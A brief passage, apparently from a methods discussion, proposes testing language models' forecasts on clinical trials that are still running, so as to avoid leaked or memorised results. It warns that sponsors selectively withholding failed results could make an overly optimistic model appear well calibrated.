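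Researchers could avoid both leaks and memory by asking models about trials that are still running, recording the forecasts and waiting for the results. They would have to follow up every trial, including the many whose sponsors never post results. If sponsors hold back more failures than successes, a test based only on posted results would make an overly optimistic model look well calibrated.
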